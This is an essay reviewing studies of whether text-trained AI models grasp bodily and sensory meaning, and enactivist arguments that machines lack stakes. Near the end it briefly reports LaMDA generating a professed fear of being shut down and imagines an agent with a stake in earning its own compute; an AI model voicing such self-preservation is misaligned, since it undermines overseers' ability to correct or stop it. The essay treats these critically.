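Psychologists have asked thousands of people how strongly they experience things by seeing, touching or smelling them, or by moving different parts of the body. An LLM can answer the same questions. If people learn some part of a word's meaning only through their bodies, a model trained on text alone should answer questions about that part incorrectly.

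### Rating words by sense and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of 4,442 words with human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is, and how easy it is to picture. Xu and colleagues used seven of these scales, which they call non-sensorimotor. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses and through actions of five body parts. The sixth sense is interoception, the feeling of bodily states such as hunger.

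Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all from 2023 and long superseded. Only GPT-4 and Gemini had been trained on images as well as text. Questions about how strongly "you" experience something repeatedly produced the answer that the model had no body, so the team asked how strongly human beings experience it instead.

People disagree about such things too, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match everybody. Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. They made 72 comparisons, one for each of four models on each of 18 scales.

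| Scales | Comparisons | No shortfall found | Models with no shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 | GPT-4 on seven scales, GPT-3.5 on four, Gemini on three, PaLM 2 on two |
| Six senses | 24 | 4 | GPT-4 only |
| Five body parts | 20 | 2 | GPT-4 only |

A small shortfall can go undetected, but that can't explain why Xu and colleagues found the fewest shortfalls on the non-sensorimotor scales. Shortfalls were easiest to detect there, because the study had 22,730 pairs of people for each of those scales, compared with only 105 for each sense and 196 for each body part.

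The paper's title fits three of the models much better than it fits GPT-4. On touch, sight and actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with one another. This may be because a model's answers resemble the average of many people's opinions, which usually predicts one person's opinion better than another single person's opinion does.

Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which compares how words relate to each other across several scales at once. The ratings of a word serve as the coordinates of a point. The distance between words *i* and *j* is

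d(*i*, *j*) = √Σ (r*ᵢₖ* − r*ⱼₖ*)²

where r*ᵢₖ* is the rating of word *i* on scale *k*, and the sum is over all the scales in the domain. Doing this for every pair of words gives a table of distances, and the analysis measures how well a model's table correlates with a person's.

Suppose someone rates pasta 3 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 5, and roses 5 and 1. Pasta is then 1 unit from noodles and about 4.5 from roses, and noodles are 5 from roses. A model whose ratings are all one point lower produces the same distances, so it matches this person perfectly. The match is poor if a model places pasta closer to roses than to noodles, even if its average ratings are right.

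On this measure, the two GPT models matched people almost as well for the senses as for the non-sensorimotor scales, with correlations about 0.02 lower. For movement, their correlations were about 0.21 lower. The two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement, with correlations more than 0.2 below their non-sensorimotor results.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortfall. People may rarely write about which parts of the body they use, in which case the models had little to learn from. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. Both explanations predict the same shortfall, so the ratings can't be used to tell which is right.

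### Whether pictures help

GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely tied to sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How closely a scale was tied to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helped, though they acknowledge that they know little about how the companies trained these models.

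Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 doesn't isolate the effect of vision, because GPT-4 was also more capable in most other ways. A more capable model might learn more from text, and if people write more about how things look than about what their torsos do, its improvement would be concentrated on the visual scales whether or not it was trained on images. Xu and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model from December 2024, and found it comparable to GPT-4, which makes it hard to attribute GPT-4's results to its training on images.

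A cleaner test compares a text model with a vision-language model built from it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell. One question is whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and another is whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when their hands are behind their back. All the models in the table date from 2023 or 2024.

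| Text model | Correct | Vision-language model built from it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 percentage points, while making Qwen2 about ten times larger, without pictures, gained 13 points. People got 86% right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, got 69%. Nearly all the models did worse on the visual questions than on those about the other senses, largely because many visual questions require imagining how a shape would look folded or turned.

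The result applies to vision added to a finished text model. Such training mainly teaches the model to connect pictures with words it already uses, and may leave its other knowledge much as it was. A model trained on both text and pictures from the start might gain more. Text may also have already supplied most of what pictures could add for questions like these. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites a finding that text-only models arrange colour words in much the same way as human colour perception does. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) cites a finding that a simple linear mapping can turn the internal states of text-only models into those of vision-language models.

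### What comes to mind

A rating question specifies which aspect of a thing the model should consider, but people normally have to think of the relevant aspect themselves. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models without that cue in May 2026, asking them to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. A person asked about art might mention a painting, a favourite concert, a feeling of awe, or creativity.

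In the main experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and moving, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations. Chlapanis and colleagues then correlated each noun's profile across the categories with its profile from a human study. The best model's correlation was about 0.37, while they estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. All the models relied more on verbal associations than people did, and less on emotions and inner states.

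The sorting seems good enough. The sorting model agreed with an expert only 67% of the time, but when people re-sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the correlations changed by about 0.01. Translation is a bigger worry, because the human participants listed properties of German words and the models saw English ones. However, a second experiment with 236 abstract words from a different study gave a similar result. The best model score in the full results was 0.36, compared with 0.91 for humans.

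The human figure of 0.97 is a rather high bar because it compares one group's average with another's. A single person would also fall well short of it, and ten answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from ten people with different lives. Still, the models' profiles correlated much more closely with one another than with people's, even though different companies made the models, so they seem to differ from people in a shared way.

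The gap between models and humans is smaller for concrete words, such as the names of objects, but the best model still reached only 0.53 on them, far below a human figure of more than 0.9. These results don't quite support the conclusion Chlapanis and colleagues draw from them, that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

They then had the models rate 751 nouns directly on 14 scales, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best average correlation with human ratings was 0.76. The main text gives a human ceiling of about 0.89, but the appendix gives 0.78, which would leave almost no gap between the best result and the ceiling. The results for individual scales are a useful check on Xu and colleagues' findings because several of the models were new in 2026.

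| Model | Free listing | Ratings, all 14 scales | Ratings, senses | Ratings, own movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Larger models did much better on the senses. Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.70 with 27 billion. Movement showed no such trend, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did slightly better on it than the 70-billion version. So the weakness that Xu and colleagues found in the senses has mostly gone, at least when the question names the sense, but the weakness in movement remains. Movement was only one scale here, though, and a question about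 "self-motion" is vaguer than one about using an arm or a leg.

### Why the two studies disagree about where the gap is

Xu and colleagues found that models did well on emotion but poorly on the senses and movement. In Chlapanis and colleagues' listing task, models mentioned the senses and movement roughly as often as people did, but mentioned emotion less often. A rating task tests whether a model can recognise that grief is an emotional word, while a listing task tests whether it brings up emotion without a hint. A model that leaves emotion out of a list may still recognise it when asked, just as someone who defines justice as a legal principle may know that injustice makes people angry.

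The studies also used different words. Xu and colleagues included many concrete nouns, for which particular senses matter a lot, while abstract nouns offer less to see or touch. A model can also mention the senses as often as people do but for different words. In the listing task, Claude Opus 4.6's correlation with people on sensing and moving was only 0.20, about as low as its result for emotion. The gap in the listing task therefore extends to every category, although the frequencies alone make it look limited to emotion.

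Chlapanis and colleagues think the models rely on verbal associations because they are trained to predict text, and doubt that making them larger will change this. They may be right, since larger models did no better at listing properties. But developers also train most of these models to be helpful assistants, and an assistant given a noun and asked for properties may well produce something like a dictionary entry. Comparing each model with its version from before assistant training would help separate the two causes.

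### Features that track the senses and emotions

If models can rate emotion but seldom mention it, information about emotion should be inside them. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, so that people can label them. They used two small Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, for which suitable autoencoders were already public.

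The researchers began with 426 nouns that human ratings tied to one of four categories, and generated ten sentences ending in each noun. They removed the noun and recorded which features were active when the model was about to produce it. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns of one category. They then prompted the models for a noun's properties and correlated each candidate's activity with human ratings of that noun.

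For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings. Some features matched the human ratings better than the model's own answers did, including features for the senses, on which these small models gave poor ratings. But choosing the best of many features makes the match look closer than it would be on new words, and a feature that tracks ratings of smell may just respond to food and flowers. Chlapanis and colleagues found that many of the features were also active for words outside their category.

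To test whether the features affect what the model writes, Chlapanis and colleagues held one at a high value in the smaller model while it listed properties. Social properties then rose by 14.7%, emotional ones by 9.4%, and sensorimotor ones by about 5% with either the sensory or the movement feature. This is evidence that the features influence the model's output. As the researchers recognise, the intervention doesn't make the model more like people, because a person doesn't become more emotional about every noun equally.

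### Teaching a model the ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap by fine-tuning a model on the human ratings, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They trained the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 other words. The scores below come from representational similarity analysis.

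| Training | Match with people on English words | Match with people on Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings, senses and movement | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings, senses only | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Training on the Dutch ratings, which did not cover movement, still raised the match on movement from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions hardly improved the model's ratings. Taste ratings also improved only modestly, perhaps because people rate most words close to zero for taste, which left the model little variation to learn from.

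The model received only words and numbers, so Wu and colleagues overstate the outcome when they describe it as more embodied and grounded representations. Still, examples about some words improved its answers about others. The model couldn't have inferred from the ratings of 2,358 words that people experience an unrelated word mainly by hearing it, unless it already had some information about that word. Fine-tuning probably worked at least partly by training the model to turn that information into a number between 0 and 5.

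The untrained model's result for sight supports this reading. GPT-4o mini's visual ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, even though the model accepts images and can describe photographs. It probably has some knowledge of which things people see but interpreted the question differently from the human raters. Some of the shortfall in earlier studies may have had the same cause, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks bodily knowledge.

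### Knowing what people say about a rose

A high score is also hard to interpret, because the ratings measure how strongly people say they experience something, not what the experience is like. A model that exactly matched the average human rating for every word would rate roses as strongly experienced by smell. Someone born without a sense of smell could give the same rating after years of hearing people talk about roses, and still not know what a rose smells like.

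Changing "you" to "human beings" in the question made this explicit. Xu and colleagues defend the change by arguing that the model still answers from its own internal representations, formed from a vast amount of human writing, so its answers reflect the concepts people share. That seems right, but it describes knowledge of what people report. In the terms of Chen, Grimm and colleagues' framework, the model understands people's testimony about roses, which is a different target from roses themselves.

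The same doubt applies to some extent to the human raters. Few had a rose in front of them, and some may have relied on what people say about roses instead of remembering the smell. If so, their ratings aren't a pure measure of bodily experience either.

Models may also have seen the answers in training, since the Glasgow and Lancaster ratings were public before any of these models appeared. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) gives such contamination, along with training on images, as a reason not to use LLMs to test what language alone conveys. It instead predicts new ratings from simple word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word by the other words it tends to appear near.

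Questions whose answers nobody has written down, such as the one about elbows and hips, are a better test than ratings. Another such question is whether a stiff knee would interfere more with climbing out of a bath or with peeling an orange while sitting in it. To answer, a model has to apply what it has learned about bodies to a new case, much as EQUATION could handle a time for which LOOK-UP had no entry. A right answer would be evidence that the model understands what bodies can do, but it would not show that the model knows what a stiff knee feels like.

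### Putting actions and their results in order

Most of the evidence so far comes from single words and short questions. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can follow what happens as somebody acts. It has 8,972 questions about 29 household activities, which a simulated robot carries out and films with its own camera.

In the forward task, the model gets a starting image and the actions in order, such as grasping a drill and opening a toolbox, and has to put shuffled images of the results in order. In the inverse task, it gets the images in order and has to arrange the actions. Sequences have between 3 and 10 images, including the starting one. The table gives the percentage of steps that were correct.

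| | Forward, 3 images | Forward, 10 images | Inverse, 3 images | Inverse, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 85 | 47 | 86 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 86 | 37 | 88 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 66 | 20 | 73 | 28 |
| Cosmos-Reason1 (2025) | 56 | 25 | 58 | 29 |

Accuracy should drop somewhat on longer sequences because they are harder to guess. Three images leave only two things to order, so a guess is right half the time, while nine things can be ordered in 362,880 ways. But people were as accurate on the long sequences as on the short ones. Most of GPT-5's errors were missing a change or reporting one that hadn't happened, so it seems to lose track of the scene more often than it misunderstands a particular action. Another model scored similarly on a smaller set of real videos, so a lack of photorealism wasn't the difficulty.

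The strongest of the 30 models are more than a year old, and models have improved so much since that the measured gap is probably out of date. The pattern of errors may last longer. GPT-5 mini mistook left-hand actions for right-hand ones about twice as often as the reverse (9.4% against 4.7% in the forward task). It also did worse when the camera had a much wider view than a human eye and, on the forward task, when the camera was half a metre higher than usual. Presumably this is because it learned from pictures taken at eye level by mostly right-handed people, so the human body shaped what it learned even though it has no body itself.

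Results from Cosmos-Reason1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on embodied data, give some support to embodied theories. It did no better than models of similar size on short sequences, but was generally better and steadier on sequences of more than five images. On the longest forward sequences, it got 25% of the steps right, compared with 17% to 18% for three models of roughly the same size. But these models differ in many other ways, so the training data may not be the reason.

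An enactivist could object that ENACT involves no enaction, because the model looks at a record of what a robot did and can't move the camera to check. This is a fair objection to calling ENACT a test of embodied cognition, but the people who took the test couldn't move the camera either. Enactivists would have to say that people succeed because of a lifetime of acting, and in that case the test is evidence for the acquisition claim at most.

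### A language model drives a robot

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera on the front. The model's task was to find a toy penguin and touch it. At each step, it received the latest image, all earlier images and its own earlier reasoning, then chose to drive forwards, reverse or turn.

It succeeded in four out of five attempts. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it had no sensor to feel. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it fully succeeded in two of five attempts. In another attempt it found the penguin but couldn't knock it over, and in the other two it never found the penguin.

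In one run, the penguin was a little to the robot's left and disappeared from view as the robot drove forwards. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin was now further to the left and turned the robot that way. In another run, GPT-5.1 drove the robot into the penguin, backed away to see whether it had fallen, and hit it again when it saw that it hadn't. These are simple examples of using sensorimotor contingencies, since GPT-5.1 chose movements for what they would bring into view. If it had never controlled a body before, it had learned these contingencies from other people's words and pictures and applied them to the robot.

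Spinelli and Martins think this challenges the view that such abilities require a body. The result does count against the simple claim that a system needs a body to acquire them, but they rather overstate its strength. There were only ten scored attempts and no other model or simple program for comparison. A program that could recognise a penguin, turn towards the side where it last saw one and drive forwards might do nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't published everything GPT-5.1 was trained on, so nobody outside the company can be sure that the training data included nothing from robots or simulations.

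GPT-5.1 could roughly account for how movement changes what the camera sees, but it didn't have the steady skill that O'Regan and Noë call mastery. It often drove forwards while the penguin was off to one side and so approached in a spiral, where a person would have turned to face it first. In the run where the penguin disappeared from view, GPT-5.1 later lost sight of it again, detected a second penguin across the room and drove towards that one instead.

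### Whether learning to control a robot improves understanding

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, come closer to what embodied theorists have in mind. Developers make them by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robots carrying out instructions. If acting improves understanding, such a model should answer questions about pushing, lifting and pouring better than the vision-language model it was built from.

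Training a vision-language model to control a robot usually makes it lose most of its original ability with words and images, according to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026). The new training overwrites what the model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can prevent this by leaving the original network unchanged and training only a small added part, but the network then can't adapt fully to controlling a robot. *VLM4VLA* (2026), which gives many vision-language models the same robot training, reports that control gets significantly worse when parts of the model stay fixed.

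Narrow training of any kind can cause forgetting. A model trained only on chess for long enough might also get worse at describing photographs. Forgetting therefore doesn't show that bodies are useless for understanding, but it does mean that nobody can cite a typical robot model as an example of understanding gained through action.

Training in the other direction has also been disappointing. Some developers first teach a model to answer questions about physical tasks and then turn it into a robot controller. *RoboAlign* (2026) tested controllers built on such versions of the 2025 model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found no significant improvement over the original, and often worse performance. So a model can get better at discussing actions without getting better at performing them, much as the patients with apraxia could explain what a hammer is for but not use one. This suggests that knowledge about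 an action and skill at it are largely separate in these models too.

Even a robot that follows instructions may not have connected the words with the movements. *LA4VLA* (2026) points out that one recording can contain thousands of images paired with actions but usually only one instruction. If every recording that shows a closed drawer comes with the instruction to open it, the model can learn to open any closed drawer it sees and ignore the words. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) notes a related problem in how training rewards a model for staying close to the recorded path of the arm, since a small change in that path can greatly change what the action means. Placing a cup and dropping it, for example, may differ only in how high the hand is when it opens.

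*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Vision-language-action models were more successful at tasks when their internal representations of what they see and read more closely matched the structure of the movements required. For example, the better models tended to represent two tasks that look alike but require different movements differently. This suggests that good control organises what a model sees around what it can do, which is close to Gibson's view of perception. But this is a correlation, and success here still means controlling the robot.

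A direct test could borrow the design of Held and Hein's kitten experiment. Experimenters would make two copies of one vision-language model. One copy would learn by controlling a robot, and the other would receive the same images and descriptions of the same movements without choosing any of them. Both would keep training on ordinary text and pictures to prevent forgetting. The experimenters would then ask both copies about objects and actions that were new to them. If the copy that controlled the robot did better, that would be evidence that acting teaches something that watching doesn't. To test whether acting also helps a model understand what people intend by the things they make, the experimenters would have to ask what an unfamiliar tool was designed for, or what a sign was meant to tell people.

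## Whether a machine without a living body can make sense of anything

Many enactivists hold that things have meaning only for a being with something to lose. A vision-language-action model loses nothing when it makes a robot drop a cup, and they regard this as a more serious obstacle to understanding than the lack of an arm. If they are right, training on text, pictures or robot recordings can't give an AI system any understanding of its own, however well it performs.

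### A bacterium and its sugar

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s for the way a living cell produces itself. The reactions inside a bacterium make its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell can't seal itself off, because it needs food, but it would dissolve if it let everything in and out. According to *Enaction for QBists* (2024), enactivists trace agency to this tension between being open and closed to the surroundings.

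A cell is also precarious, meaning that it falls apart unless it keeps doing what sustains it. A pebble, by contrast, can last for a million years by doing nothing. A candle flame is precarious too, since its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but people don't think the wax means anything to the flame. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added a requirement he called adaptivity. If an adaptive system is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, it changes course before it reaches them. Autopoiesis alone only separates the living from the dead, so it takes adaptivity for conditions to be better or worse for an organism while it lives.

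The bacterium *E. coli* swims in short, fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. While the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the source. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, treat a bacterium in a sugar gradient as a model case of an agent. It meets three conditions that Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues set out in 2009:

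- Individuality: it produces its own parts and separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: its need to keep going makes some things good for it, such as sugar, and others bad, such as a poison that damages its membrane.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its own behaviour, since it swims up the gradient instead of drifting with the current.

Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way an organism relates to its surroundings according to its needs. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of what the bacterium needs, not because of anything in the sugar's chemistry. Even a very simple organism therefore lives among things that are good or bad for it.

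### The argument from stakes

The enactive argument about machines extends this idea from sugar to meaning in general:

1. Something has meaning for a system only if the system has concerns, so that things can go well or badly for it.
2. Concerns arise only in a system that keeps itself in existence and would otherwise fall apart.
3. Present AI systems do not keep themselves in existence.
4. So nothing has meaning for present AI systems.

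The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than it may sound. The scratched arrow has meaning for the walker because she wants to reach the hut before dark. A model has no such aim, so the arrow can't matter to it in that way. But unless the first premise covers understanding as well as importance, the argument doesn't settle whether the model can work out what the maker meant.

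It is doubtful that understanding requires concern. A historian can work out what a 4,000-year-old delivery note for barley says without caring whether the barley arrived. An enactivist will answer that she cares about getting the translation right, and that she learned to read in the course of a life full of concerns. The second point only repeats the claim that concern is needed to acquire understanding. The first reduces the necessary concern to very little, and some people seem to lack even that. Someone with severe depression may have stopped caring about almost everything and still be able to read a bus timetable. Her body still regulates itself, but it is hard to see how regulating her blood sugar helps her understand that "8.15" is a departure time.

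In their 2024 book *The Blind Spot*, Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser offer a better reason for linking understanding to concerns. Frank, announcing the book in Big Think, described experience as the precondition for everything else, including every theory. The cognitive scientist Tom Froese reports in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* that the three also maintain that no AI system comes close to realising relevance, which roughly means picking out what matters in a situation from everything that is true of it. Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar objection to early AI. He thought the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant, not storing millions of them. A living thing has an advantage here, because its needs already determine what matters to it.

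This would be a powerful argument if AI systems still failed at the task. But Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023), in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, had already conceded that LLMs seem, in a practical sense, to know which facts are relevant in many situations. Someone who asks a current model for a route to the hut with a pram can expect it to mention the stiles. The stiles matter to the person with the pram and not to the model, so a system can select what is relevant to someone else's concerns without having any of its own. Frank and his co-authors could reply, correctly, that this relevance is only borrowed, but they could then no longer use poor performance to support their argument.

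Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, start instead from the nature of language, which they regard as an activity, "languaging", that people carry on together. They identify embodiment, participation and precariousness as features of this activity that LLMs lack. To participate, in their sense, is to help regulate an exchange that also affects oneself. The exchange is precarious because it may break down, with consequences for the people in it. One of their examples is "algospeak", coded vocabulary that people use to get past automatic moderation online, such as "unalive" for "kill". People invented such words because they risked losing an account or an audience. A model can easily learn the words but does not face that risk.

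Birhane and McGann also accuse the field of assuming that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that he knows nobody who thinks LLMs are complete in either respect. His objection is fair, but it doesn't defeat their main argument, because an LLM trained on more data would still be a bystander rather than a participant. However, that argument sets the standard at linguistic agency, which requires more than understanding. Someone who overhears people arguing on a train can follow every word without taking part or risking anything.

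### Where concerns come from

The bacterium raises a difficulty for the second premise, which ties concerns to self-maintenance. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. Enactivists can call this a mistake by the standard of the cell's own metabolism. But it is also a mistake by a standard that comes from natural selection. The bacterium's ancestors survived partly because their receptors led them to food, so that is what the receptors are for. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this kind of history to argue that training can give a model's internal states something to represent, and so the possibility of error. If they are right, a system can get things wrong without maintaining itself.

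An enactivist may answer that a thing can have a standard to meet without caring whether it meets it, as a mousetrap can fail at its job without minding. That is a good reply, but it is far from obvious that a bacterium minds either. Minding seems to require feeling, and nobody has shown that self-maintenance is enough to produce feeling. Enactivists disagree about whether "sense-making" means the same thing in a bacterium and in a person. Kartasheva, in *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, observes that they have stretched the concept from cells to language and existential questions, which makes it hard to say where interactions between people and AI belong.

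People's concerns also often conflict with staying alive. A hunger striker cares more about her cause than about food. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they hold that a self-sustaining network of habits can have its own norms, in addition to those of metabolism. They use themselves as an example, since they see themselves as philosophers and struggle to write their lines correctly. Including these norms makes the theory much more believable about human beings, but it weakens the case against machines. If a pattern of habits can generate concerns, the absence of a metabolism doesn't settle whether an artificial system could have them. Such habits may need a living body to form, but that needs a separate argument.

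### What keeps an LLM going

The third premise is the safest. Barandiaran and Almendros apply their conditions to ChatGPT and also consider additions that turn an LLM into an "agent", such as memory, planning and access to tools.

| Condition | LLM answering a question | LLM agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Engineers and data centres keep it running | The same |
| Normativity | Its standards come from training and the prompt | A person sets the goal, though the agent can set smaller ones |
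| Interactional asymmetry | It responds when somebody prompts it | It can take many steps after one prompt, partly guided by its own notes |

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's supporting points are weaker than their overall verdict. They argue that an LLM has no norms of its own because its training minimised an error that engineers had defined, but natural selection also shaped bacteria from outside. The relevant difference is that a bacterium still needs sugar to survive, whereas a trained model no longer needs to predict anything to stay in existence. They also say that an LLM never recognises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. That claim no longer holds, because later reasoning models often notice an error partway through a problem and go back.

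An agent like the imaginary money-making one that Ma and Narayanan describe might have to pay for its own computing, and its server would shut down if it earned too little. The agent would seem to have a stake in earning money, and might well behave as if it did, but the file that stores the model does not decay while the server is off. Somebody could start it again a year later and find it unchanged, whereas a starved bacterium cannot be revived.

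A model's statements about itself are poor evidence of whether it can make sense of anything. In 2022 LaMDA, a Google chatbot, generated a reply to an engineer describing a very deep fear of being shut down. Durt and colleagues compare this with the pleas of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and point out that a machine afraid of being shut down is an old cliché. A system trained on enough fiction could produce such a reply whether or not it had anything at stake.

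### Froese's dilemma

For decades, embodied and enactive theorists thought that a system without a living being's perspective couldn't produce fluent, sensible language. Froese argues that LLMs now force them to accept either that these systems are sense-makers despite having no biological body, or that this level of linguistic competence doesn't require sense-making.

Froese proposes that LLMs are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker whose embodiment depends on technology. Much of the case for denying that AI systems make sense of anything rested on their past failures, and he thinks LLMs have in practice overcome one of the main ones, the problem of common-sense knowledge. He also thinks enactivists would weaken their own position too much if they accepted that LLMs are competent but denied that they make sense of anything. Thompson and his co-authors claim that human cognition is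 inseparable from lived experience. If a system can have the competence without the experience, it becomes unclear what the experience contributes to the competence in people. Under Froese's proposal, enactivists could ask which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

Froese had earlier argued for the other side as second author of the 2023 paper, another version of which is titled *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. The paper already recognised that if meaningful language and understanding were as closely linked as the classic arguments assumed, the success of LLMs might be a reason to credit them with understanding, but it rejected that link.

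Durt and colleagues offer another explanation of LLMs' competence with language. When people speak, the words they have already said limit what can sensibly come next, and familiar phrases guide the rest. Speakers also combine pieces of language that others have used before. Durt and colleagues compare a language to a glove that many hands have shaped and that now shapes how each new hand can move. People's sense-making leaves patterns in what they write, and an LLM extracts and recombines those patterns, so its output resembles an empty glove moved by electronic control. Readers then supply the missing context and, out of habit, assume there is an author.

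They tested GPT-3 with a question from a survey about people's experiences of the Covid pandemic. It answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus, and that it had never experienced anything like them before. Many people would have written much the same, but GPT-3 had not been through a pandemic. Producing a convincing report of this kind therefore doesn't require having had the experience.

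The pattern explanation also partly answers Froese's worry. A path to a hut exists because generations of walkers wanted to get there, though after heavy rain a stream may run along it without any such aim. In the same way, lived experience could be essential to how people created the patterns of language, even though a machine can now use them without it. The machine's competence would then depend on people's sense-making rather than its own.

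But unlike a stream, which can't leave its path, LLMs can handle questions that nobody has asked before. The phrase "recombining patterns" is broad enough to cover almost anything they do. If a model can say what the maker would have scratched if the bridge had been down, it must be using some quite abstract patterns about what people want and believe. On a model-based account of understanding, that might be enough to understand an intention. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, cites Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner's warning against dismissing a neural network simply by redescribing it as a collection of statistical calculations. The same warning applies to redescribing it as a collage.

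The second option still seems better than the first. Fluent answers are evidence of sense-making only if nothing else explains them, and the traces of human sense-making explain them reasonably well. To defend the first option, Froese needs to identify an LLM's concerns or define sense-making so that it no longer requires any. LLMs might qualify under the new definition, but the argument from stakes would then no longer apply to them. The second option has a drawback too, because enactivists who take it can no longer cite people's skill with language as evidence that the skill requires a living body.

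### When a person supplies the concerns

Some recent work tries to avoid the choice by looking at the person and the machine together. Participatory sense-making requires two autonomous partners, and Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, agree that an LLM is not one. But they think calling it just another tool is too hasty, since people don't normally converse with tools. They propose the term "susceptive sense-making" for an exchange that has the shape of a conversation but in which one side takes up and carries all the meaning. That side is the human, who alone has a body, a history and a stake in how the exchange goes.

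They compare this with reading a novel. A reader who skims a slow description can feel that she is working against the pace somebody set, and Yanna Popova has argued that reader and text together create a narrator with whom the reader interacts. An LLM's text has no particular author who could resist the reader, and comes instead from the writing of a vast number of people, blended in training. Barandiaran and Almendros call the LLM a "library-that-talks".

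Cuffari and colleagues suggest this smoothness gives the user more interpretive work. In chat logs that Marlou Rasenberg and her colleagues studied, people opened with remarks such as "this is not a task", and ChatGPT produced a long answer before they had finished setting up their request. The users learned to write prompts that prevented this. But the logs came from early users, and developers can train a model to wait. If models come to do more of the interpretive work, a difference in effort will no longer support Cuffari and colleagues' argument, and they will have to base it on who has a stake.

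Enactivists find it harder to explain an exchange that involves no people. One software agent can write a fault report and another can read it and fix the fault, with nobody looking until the next day. On the enactivist account, neither agent made sense of the report. That is consistent, but enactivists then need something other than sense-making to explain why the second agent fixed the right thing.

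Noller calls LLMs "linguistic enactors", which take part in human sense-making by responding in dialogue rather than through a body. He thinks they become part of how people form purposes and act, and don't just influence people's thinking from outside. *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* takes from the sociologist Elena Esposito the related view that LLMs participate in communication without understanding it.

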